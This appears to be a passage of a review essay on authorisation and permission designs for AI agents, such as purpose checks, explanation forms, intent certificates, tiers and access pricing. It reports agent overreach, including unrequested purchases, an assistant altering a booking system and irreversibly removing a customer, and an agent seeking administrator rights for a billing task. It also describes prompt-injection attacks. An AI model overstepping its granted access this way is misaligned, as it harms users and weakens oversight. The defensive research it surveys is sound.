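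*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a different remedy, letting people decide in advance. The analysis covered 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with the trip's budget. One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

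The rules gave the weakest protection. People with rules blocked 39.6% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action and 53.9% for those who had a model's help, though the difference from the model group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action. It isn't clear why. Anyone who had chosen "never" was not asked about that kind of action, which removed some of the people most likely to refuse, but that may not account for the whole difference.

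In the group with a model's help, the model referred all 7 overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. The model had judged each action against the user's task, but the prompt only described the action in neutral terms, and participants did not learn why the model had referred it. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that showing the original instruction beside the action would have helped, though they studied different tasks and combined the instruction with a log of events.

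Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many of them probably found useful. Only 21% to 48% let it post publicly that they were travelling. An action can go beyond the user's request and still be welcome, and only the user can decide whether it is.

The standing rules were also weak because they specified a kind of action but not a task. "Ask me before spending money" covers both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had mentioned. "Ask me" was a reasonable choice, because a stricter rule would have blocked both purchases and a looser one would have allowed both. A rule could separate them in advance only if it included a purpose, such as "spend money only on transport that I have asked for".

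## Turning a stated purpose into a claim that can be checked

A rule such as "spend money only on transport I have asked for" works only if software can tell what a payment is for. Database researchers faced the same problem more than twenty years ago, when they tried to design databases that would release personal data only for purposes the person had agreed to.

### Databases that ask for a purpose

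In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) designed a database that stores purposes alongside the data. Their example is an online bookseller. One customer, Alice, lets the shop use her data only to handle her purchase, while Bob also agrees to book recommendations. Each customer's records list the purposes that customer agreed to. Every query must include a purpose, and the database hides any record that doesn't list it. A query marked "recommendations" therefore finds Bob's books but not Alice's.

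*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) arranges purposes in a tree, with "general purpose" at the top and broad purposes such as marketing below it. Marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing, which divide further. Permission for one purpose covers everything below it in the tree, while a prohibition also covers the broader purposes above it. If a customer allows every use except third-party marketing, an employee who gives the purpose as "marketing" gets no data, because marketing includes the prohibited use, but one who gives it as "direct marketing by email" does.

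A vague purpose is a disadvantage in this system. The vaguest one, "general purpose", fails if the customer prohibits anything.

The system designed by Byun and colleagues checks only whether an employee's role allows the purpose they state, so an employee can state an acceptable purpose and then do something else. In the bookseller example, a dishonest customer service employee called Mallory wants to steal the customers' email addresses and marks the query "purchase". The query passes every access check, because customer service regularly needs those addresses to answer questions about orders. The theft shows only in the pattern of access, since the query reads the records of far more customers than usual, including many whose orders are complete. Agrawal and colleagues proposed software to flag such queries. They also suggested giving customers a log of who had read their data, so that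 a customer could ask why the shop had looked up their address long after their purchase.

Job roles are a poor guide to purpose. A doctor may read the same file once to treat the patient and once for research, as Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009) point out in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*. They proposed inferring the purpose from the workflow, the series of steps that the access belongs to. If an examination and a prescription follow, the doctor is reading the file for treatment. This removes the need to trust anyone's stated purpose, but the organisation has to define its workflows in advance, which is difficult when an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

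Jafari and colleagues also noticed that a stated purpose can name a kind of task when the person meant one particular task. A customer who gives a bookshop her address "for delivering goods" means the delivery of her own book, but the phrase covers delivering any goods to anyone. The researchers knew of no system that captured this difference.

### Replacing the sentence with a form

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, assume that an agent's reason may be false. Their system replaces the free-form reason with a form that has separate fields, most of which software can compare with records the agent does not control. In their sample form, an agent asks to export up to 50 records from one collection for the user to download.

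| What the agent declares | What the software compares it with | What happens if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task, such as "export" | The kinds of task that the user's request allows | Deny |
| The tool | The tool in the actual call, and the tools available for this task | Deny |
| The resource, such as one collection of records | The resource in the call and in the user's request | Deny |
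| The size of the effect, the data fields involved and the destination | The call and the user's request | Deny if they conflict, review if an entry is missing |
| The policy rules that apply | The organisation's current policy | Deny if a rule is wrong, review if it is missing |
| The level of risk | The organisation's own rating | Review if the agent understates it |
| How uncertain the agent is | Nothing | Review if the agent declares high uncertainty |
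| Any untrusted content, such as a web page, that the action depends on | The software's own record of that content | Deny if the agent leaves it out |
| References to the user's request, the policy and the call | The current versions | Deny if out of date, review if missing |
| A summary in words | Nothing | No effect |

The check has three possible outcomes. "Allow" means the claim matches the records and the tool is not high-risk. "Review" produces a draft that cannot run until someone approves it, and the software must then check all the facts again before the action runs. "Deny" stops the action, and one contradiction is enough for a denial, however good the rest of the form is.

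For anything with a size, such as a number of records or a sum of money, the rule is that the action must stay within what the agent declared, and the declaration must stay within what the user authorised. If x is the amount in the action, e the amount in the agent's explanation and c the amount the user authorised, then:

x ≤ e ≤ c

For sets, such as the data fields the agent wants to read, the rule is X ⊆ E ⊆ C, meaning each set is contained in the next.

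Suppose the user authorised an export of up to 100 records. An agent that declares 50 and exports 50 passes. If it declares 50 but tries to export 80, it fails the first half of the rule, even though 80 is within the user's limit. If it declares a million to avoid declaring too few, it fails the second half, however few records it exports. The second half therefore catches overly broad declarations, which are the numerical equivalent of a vague purpose.

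The written summary, where an agent would normally state its purpose, does not affect the decision. The software can check what the agent intends to do and to which data, but not its reason for doing it.

### How well it works

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios from eight basic tasks, such as creating an expense or deleting a record. The full system denied all 96 scenarios in which the claim or the action contradicted the records. It sent all 32 scenarios with gaps or lesser problems to review, and handled the eight correct requests as intended.

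They then removed some of the checks. A version that accepted any written reason allowed 60 of the 96 contradictions. Requiring a properly completed form, without checking the entries against anything, only reduced this to 55. Checking the form against the action, but not against the user's authorisation or the organisation's other records, reduced it to 35. A more detailed form therefore achieves little unless something checks the entries.

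The same researchers wrote the rules and the expected answers, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules but not how it would fare against real attackers. The tests carried out no actions and assumed that the records used for comparison were correct.

The comparison also didn't include a version that checked the action directly against the user's authorisation and ignored the agent's claim. That simpler check would stop an export of 500 records when the user had authorised 100, whatever the agent declared. The results therefore don't show how much the claim contributes. Comparing the action with the claim can reveal a mismatch within the authorised range, as when an agent declares 50 records and exports 80, but nobody has measured how often that would expose a serious problem.

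Language models had mixed success at filling in the form. Four models wrote claims for 12 tasks, twice each, and the system reached the intended decision in 71 of 96 first attempts. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B succeeded every time. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B succeeded in only 7 of 24 attempts, mostly because it got the format wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded whenever it responded, but the service returned no answer in a third of its attempts. After the models received feedback and tried again, the total fell to 66. None of the 64 attempts that should have ended in denial ended in permission.

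Zhu and Wang also adapted 12 attacks on a banking agent from AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests. No version of the system let the attacks run immediately, because the banking tools were high-risk and always required review. The full system denied them outright, which is an advantage if a tired reviewer would approve nearly everything.

### Reasons that can only tighten a decision

The claim check is one of three checks, along with the organisation's ordinary permission rules and its controls on risky actions. Each returns "allow", "review" or "deny", and the strictest result applies. A claim can therefore change "allow" to "review" or "deny", but it can never make a decision less strict.

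This rule makes sense because an agent can write a good reason whether or not it is true, so a good reason proves little. A contradiction is stronger evidence, because an agent that understands its task and describes it honestly should seldom declare one file and open another. An agent that does so may be confused, under an attacker's influence or hiding something, and all of these are grounds for stopping. A gap is weaker evidence, since the agent may have struggled with the form, as Nemotron did, so sending it to review is proportionate.

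The rule also limits the damage a persuasive agent can do. Because a reason can only make the decision stricter, an attacker who controls the agent gains nothing by giving a persuasive reason instead of none. If reasons could also make decisions more lenient, the attacker would only have to find one that works. A reviewer that follows the rule can therefore catch bad requests with vague reasons without letting persuasive reasons get other bad requests approved, although it will also stop some harmless requests with vague reasons.

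A program can follow this rule exactly, but a person or a language model will find it harder because neither can easily disregard a persuasive reason after reading it. The reviewer could instead decide before reading the reason, then read it and consider only whether to be stricter. Zhu and Wang warn that even a form that software has checked may make a reviewer more confident when the records behind it are wrong.

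Honest agents still gain from having a good reason under this rule, because filling in the form completely and accurately lets them carry out low- or medium-risk actions without waiting for a person. If they leave gaps in the form, they have to wait.

A good reason can also lead the reviewer to better evidence. If the agent cites a support ticket, for example, the ticket itself may justify the access, though the citation alone does not. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*: a trusted directory can help establish who is authorised to receive a report, but it cannot authorise the agent to disclose anything more.

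The rule has a drawback when the user's instruction is vague, as with the agent that exports a server list to "sort out our cloud costs". The agent can't get approval even if its explanation is true, so someone has to interrupt the user to ask. A company that finds this happening often could change its policy to allow such exports, which would be safer than letting agents argue for them one at a time.

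### Other ways to get the facts

Three related designs rely on facts from outside the agent's account.

**Intent certificates** set the outer limit in the containment rule, which is what the user authorised. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that derives a short-lived certificate from the user's own message and ignores attachments, web pages and anything the agent wrote. If the user asks for a summary of recent records, the certificate covers reading and summarising, and the software hides the export tool even if the agent's account has permission to export. If the user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers only the search. The software issues a second one for the deletion after the user has chosen the record.

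In 306 trials with language models, the combined system did not complete any unsafe actions. Its measured acceptance of unsafe authority still ranged from 9% to 27%, but only in drafts that never ran. Zhu and Wang say the main remaining problem is the precision of the certificates. If the software interprets a vague instruction too broadly, every later check will use a limit that is too loose.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes **Justification Proofs**, which replace the agent's reason with a record that the surrounding system compiles. The record covers the proposed action, the current state of the systems involved, the policies that apply, the risk, and the limits on any access granted. Several independent evaluators, which may include people, examine the same record. If they approve it, the system issues a temporary credential that cannot exceed those limits.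 For example, if an agent wanted to shut down a server because it "appears unused", the record would include the server's traffic, its owner and the systems that depend on it, and might require another traffic check just before the shutdown.

Commit-time authorisation addresses approvals that no longer apply when the agent acts. The service checks the approval at the moment it makes the change. The approval must still be valid, cover that exact change and rest on facts that are still true. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other 5, it remained in force after the facts had changed, for instance because someone had rewritten the approved script.

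A single approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose one approval is still valid but applies to an old version of a document, while another applied to the current version but has been withdrawn. A careless check could combine the validity of the first with the version of the second, and allow a change that nobody currently approves. In one set of coding tasks, an ordinary service published all 12 changes whose approval the owner had withdrawn, while a service protected by Santos-Grueiro's method published none of them.

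### No common language for purposes

Authorization systems can check operations, amounts and approvals more easily than purposes. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, there is still no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing human-approved task purposes so that the service holding the data can enforce them. An OAuth scope such as "files.read" specifies an operation, but not the task, the relevant documents or when the task is finished. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a program add structured details about a particular transaction, but someone still has to translate an ordinary instruction into those details.

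The form in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* has the same limitation. The kinds of task it lists, such as "export", describe what the agent does rather than why. The form has a field for where the data goes but none for who benefits.

The purpose tree contains real purposes, but each company would draw its own tree, and one company's "analysis" might include uses that another would call marketing. In an earlier report, *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2004) suggested attaching a set of equivalent keywords to each purpose so that different organisations' systems could match them. That helps with synonyms, but not when two companies use the same word for different things.

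Even with an agreed vocabulary, a standard purpose would need limits specific to the task. For example, a customer might give an address only for the delivery of one book. The FBI's ready-made list of reasons was a vocabulary of sorts, but the same entry could be used for thousands of searches.

### One request, filled in twice

Suppose the support manager has told the agent to count November's refund requests, and the company's software has turned her instruction into limits. The agent may read up to 2,000 messages from November in the support mailbox, and the result goes to her. The table shows two invented permission requests in a simplified version of Zhu and Wang's form, with extra fields for the dates, the beneficiary and the output.

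| Field | Vague request | Specific request | What someone can now check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "To improve the customer experience" | "To count November's refund requests" | Whether this is what the manager asked for |
| Kind of task | Blank | Read and count | Whether her instruction allows both |
| Resource | Blank | The support mailbox | Whether the call opens this mailbox and no other |
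| Dates | Blank | 1–30 November | Whether the call stays within November |
| Amount | Blank | Up to 2,000 messages | Whether the call stays within this limit, and the limit within her authorisation |
| Beneficiary | "The business" | The support manager | Whether she wants the count |
| Destination | Blank | The support manager | Whether the agent sends the result to anyone else |
| Output | Blank | One number | Whether the result contains anything else |

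The vague request contains almost nothing that could contradict the records, but the software sends it to review because it has blank fields. The reviewer can return the form for the agent to complete. The form also makes vagueness easier to measure, because two people will agree about whether a field is empty. An agent could try to avoid blanks by entering "all messages" and "any date", but those entries would exceed the manager's authorisation.

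The specific request can go ahead if the call matches it. If the call is for 20,000 messages but the agent declared 2,000, the software denies it. If the agent also declares 20,000 on the form, the two match but exceed what the manager authorised, so the software still denies the call.

Some misuse would still get through. For example, the agent could use the same messages to rank customers by how much they complain. The output field would reveal the ranking if the agent included it in the result, but not if the agent sent the manager only her number and saved the ranking in its own notes.

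## Whether agents should have to name purposes and beneficiaries

A company could require its agents to name a specific purpose and a beneficiary even if vague reasons turned out to be useless as a warning sign. Many companies require receipts for expenses, and that rule would make sense even if honest and dishonest employees lost their receipts equally often, because a receipt lets someone check the amount. Similarly, a stated purpose gives an auditor something to compare with what the agent did.

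A supporter of the requirement could argue that:

1. A specific purpose lets the reviewer narrow the permission to what the task needs.
2. An auditor can later check the agent's actions against it.
3. The names of the beneficiary and of whoever set the task show who answers for the access.
4. Having to name a purpose makes the agent, or its user, work out what the access is for.
5. For at least some requests, these benefits outweigh the costs.

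### Objections to the argument

Reviewers can often narrow a permission without hearing from the agent. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary software enforces the policy. The model receives only the user's request and other information that an attacker cannot easily influence. If Alice asks for replies to urgent work emails, the agent may send mail only from her account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and may not delete anything. Each rule comes with a readable explanation. In a small test with an older model, an agent completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks under Conseca, compared with 14 without restrictions and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change.

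Conseca still relies on a purpose, but takes it from the user. A company could therefore require a recorded purpose without making the agent write it. This works less well for a request such as Tsai and Bagdasarian's "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", where the policy model has no way to determine which tasks the email contains.

Checking an agent's actions against its stated purpose will miss overreach that serves that purpose. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. "To book this class for my user" would have been a specific and truthful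 reason for both actions, so stated purposes need to come with limits on how the agent may pursue them.

An agent's statement is also a poor basis for assigning responsibility. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes an authorisation framework, treats delegation as a contract that defines who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. A purpose that only the agent has written down is not a contract, because nobody else has agreed to it. If the agent names the finance director as the beneficiary, the record may make her look responsible for access she never wanted. The beneficiary's name should come from the record of who set the task, or the director should confirm it.

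There is little evidence that naming a purpose makes agents more careful. In the OverAct experiment, requiring models to justify each tool call reduced unnecessary calls only when the models also had to remove the unjustified ones. Having to name a purpose may help users more, because an agent that cannot find a specific purpose in "sort out our cloud costs" has a reason to ask what the user wants.

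### Rival approaches

One alternative is to enforce narrow access and disregard the agent's reasons. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, which calls for long-established principles, including least privilege and a fresh check on every access. In their design, a temporary agent receives only the data its task needs, and the system shuts it down afterwards. The system can respond to a request for withheld data by telling the agent to get an explicit justification from the user.

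Narrow access limits what an agent can do even when the agent lies, so a company should prefer it wherever its systems allow it, though many systems do not. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found almost no formally defined policies or deterministic enforcement, in which the same action always gets the same answer. When a company can grant only a broad role, a stated purpose at least lets it check how the agent used that role.

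A second approach is to judge actions by their consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It calls for human approval of actions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. The agencies also recommend least privilege, so they do not treat this approach as a complete substitute.

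Consequences are a good guide to how closely to examine a request, but they do not show whether an action belongs to the task. Users care about both. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. Reversibility can also mislead, because reading a private file changes nothing, but nobody can take back its contents once the agent has shared them.

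*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes permitting an action only if the command comes from an authorised source, the overall task is legitimate, the action serves that task and the information stays within its proper boundaries. A stated purpose mainly helps in judging whether the action serves the task.

The third alternative is to let agents work without asking for permission. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that constant interruptions are incompatible with the automation that agents are meant to provide. They still consider permissions essential, but want software to predict what each user would decide.

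### Predicting what users would allow

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel service. They could agree or refuse, either just this once or always. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need.

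People shared too much far more often than too little. They shared data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly recognised it as unnecessary. They had been warned that the assistant might ask for too much, so people without a warning might share even more.

These results partly support the requirement. People decide better when they know what the task needs, and a specific purpose can help them work that out. But they will also accept a false claim of need, which weakens the case for the requirement.

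The researchers then built a model that learned from each person's past decisions and from those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 66.9% when it had no history for that person. A model like this could spare users many prompts. But it predicts what someone would approve without judging whether the task needs it, so if people share too much, it will share too much on their behalf.

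### What standards and official guidance require

The GDPR requires organisations to specify their purposes for processing personal data, but neither it nor the joint guidance from the six agencies requires an agent to attach a purpose to each request. The guidance comes closest when it recommends systems that flag "discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviours", which can work only if the agent has stated an intention.

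*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes an internet standard for how agents obtain access. An agent may include a "justification", which a server acting for the user should display and may log. An agent can also propose a "mission", a description of what it intends to accomplish. If the mission is approved, the server considers later requests in light of it. Justifications and missions are both optional, and the August 2026 text is a draft that may change.

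Pirch and colleagues suggest that an agent's add-on skills could declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do. A skill's developer would have to write the declaration before any user had set a task, so the developer could explain what the skill does but not why an agent needs it for that task.

### What the requirement would cost

The most obvious drawback is interruption. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that the agent was no faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% approved by default. If requests were longer, probably fewer people would read them carefully and more would approve by default.

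A requirement that covered every small request would also produce boilerplate. An agent might write "needed for the current task" hundreds of times a day. That is harmless when the agent is asking to open a text file, but reviewers who get used to skipping the sentence may also skip it when the agent asks to control a server.

A completed purpose field can make people feel safer than they are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who decided on each action, but felt no less in control.

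Specific reasons can also reveal private information. The six agencies list users' prompts and goals among the sensitive data that make agent systems attractive to attackers. If an agent requests access to a calendar "to find a time for her chemotherapy", everyone who can read the access log learns about her illness. "To book an appointment for the user" would be specific enough for most reviewers, and the details could stay in the user's own records.

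### A rule with three tiers

A company could reduce these costs by requiring more explanation only for more powerful access.

| Tier | Access | What the request must include | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading ordinary material within the task's area | Nothing from the agent; the software records the task | Software |
| Middle | Reading sensitive data or looking in new places; making changes that someone can undo | What the agent wants to find or produce, where it will work and when it will finish; the beneficiary, if this is not the user | Software or a reviewing model |
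| High | Administrator powers, standing access, or changes nobody can undo | A specific purpose, a named beneficiary, an end date, and why less access would not be enough | A person |

The software should assign the tier based on the access requested, because an agent that chose its own tier could understate the risk. The six agencies similarly say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve something.

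When an agent fixing a failing test asks to read another file in the same project, a written purpose would only repeat what the user already knows, so the low tier does not require one. Of the practitioners surveyed, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing when access had clear limits. But 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data, so a file containing passwords belongs in a higher tier even if the agent only asks to read it.

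Purposes are harder to specify for exploratory work, because almost anything could be relevant to a fault. Limits on where and for how long the agent can look therefore restrict it more than the stated purpose does. For example, a request to read a payment server's logs for an hour to find out why payments are failing satisfies the middle tier. If the logs point to the customer database, the agent has to make another request and cite what it found. Repairing the fault is a separate purpose and needs its own permission.

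Security testing can work the same way, but a specific reason does not override the client's rules, as with the helpdesk ticket in ScopeBench.

The last case is an agent that asks for permanent administrator rights "to keep the cloud account running smoothly". The request fails the high tier because it has no specific purpose, beneficiary or end date. Better wording would not fix the more basic problem that permanent access outlasts any task that could justify it. The company should normally grant the powers for one job at a time, as the six agencies recommend for privileged actions. Most practitioners (56.1%) said they would never give an agent root or sudo access, meaning full control of a machine. If a company needs an agent to do administrative work every night, it can approve that job, name the person responsible for it and set a date to review it.

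This could save a lot of time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took about 33 seconds per decision with the most effective approval screen. At that speed, one person would need more than six and a half hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. If only 5% of them reached the high tier, an invented figure, the work would take about 20 minutes.

### Counting what the agent already has

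Tiers that consider each request alone have a loophole, since an agent could gather a great deal of access through small requests. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, addresses this by putting a price on access. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. The price per minute is:

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

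Each w is the power of one borrowed permission. In the researchers' example, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. Each h starts at 1 and rises with the number of recent requests, including refused ones. With their example settings, a fifth request made immediately after four others costs twice as much as it would alone. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses a request that would give the agent all three.

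The agent draws on a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the system takes back everything the agent has borrowed. A request that exceeds the budget goes to the owner.

In one illustration, an agent repairing a faulty build borrows read access first and adds write access only once it knows what to change. This costs 93 units, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240. In another, a planted instruction makes an agent request one private code repository after another. The price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent can't afford a ninth repository. The owner then sees a single request for 22 repositories from an agent that was supposed to summarise reported problems. These figures come from a short simulation, and nobody has yet tested whether agents respond to the prices.

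The system does not need the agent's reason, so an agent can't easily gain access with a persuasive explanation. But the system cannot distinguish an agent following a planted instruction from one doing an honest investigation that needs many files. A company could combine the two ideas by moving a request up a tier when its price gets high. The agent would then have to explain itself once its accumulated access, rather than any one request, had become a concern.

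### What to do with a vague request

A reviewer who receives a vague request can ask for the missing detail. Under AAuth, a user might ask, "Why do you need write access to my calendar?" The agent must then answer, change its request or withdraw it. Hardt recommends a limit of five rounds and says servers must treat the answers as untrusted. One round should usually be enough to supply a missing purpose, and each extra round gives a persuasive agent another chance to find wording that wins approval.

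The reviewer can also grant less than the agent requested, such as an hour of read access instead of a week of write access. The reviewer then often doesn't need to ask about purposes and beneficiaries, because the agent can request more access later if it needs it. Limited access is still unsuitable for passwords or medical records, where even a brief look could do harm.

Another option is to check with the named beneficiary. The support manager could confirm that she wants the count of refund requests, but she couldn't confirm that the agent needs the access.

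A request should go to a person if it is still vague after one question or if it seeks powerful access. That person may decide to do the job themselves. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that asked to delete an entire C drive. This interviewee asks agents why they want to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it himself or herself.

A refusal should also be specific. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. An agent that receives only a "no" when it requests an administrator role may look for another way to get the same powers.

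### The billing request under this rule

Claude's attempt to use a full administrator role for a task that called for read-only billing access would fall in the high tier, and the reviewer could refuse it based on the instruction alone.

Suppose instead that the user writes only "sort out our cloud costs", and the agent requests the administrator role to "manage the cloud account and support the team". When the reviewer asks what the agent will do and for whom, it answers that it needs to read October's invoices for the finance department. That moves the request to the middle tier, because invoices are sensitive but reading them doesn't require administrator powers. Once the finance department confirms it wants the work done, the reviewer grants a billing viewer role until Friday. At the example prices for elastic least privilege, the administrator role would have cost at least nine times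 as much per minute, and the agent could have held it for less than seven minutes at a time.

The agent might also answer that the billing viewer role cannot open invoices because of how the company set up its account. This could be true, so someone who knows the account should check. If the agent is right, the company can create a role that can only read invoices.
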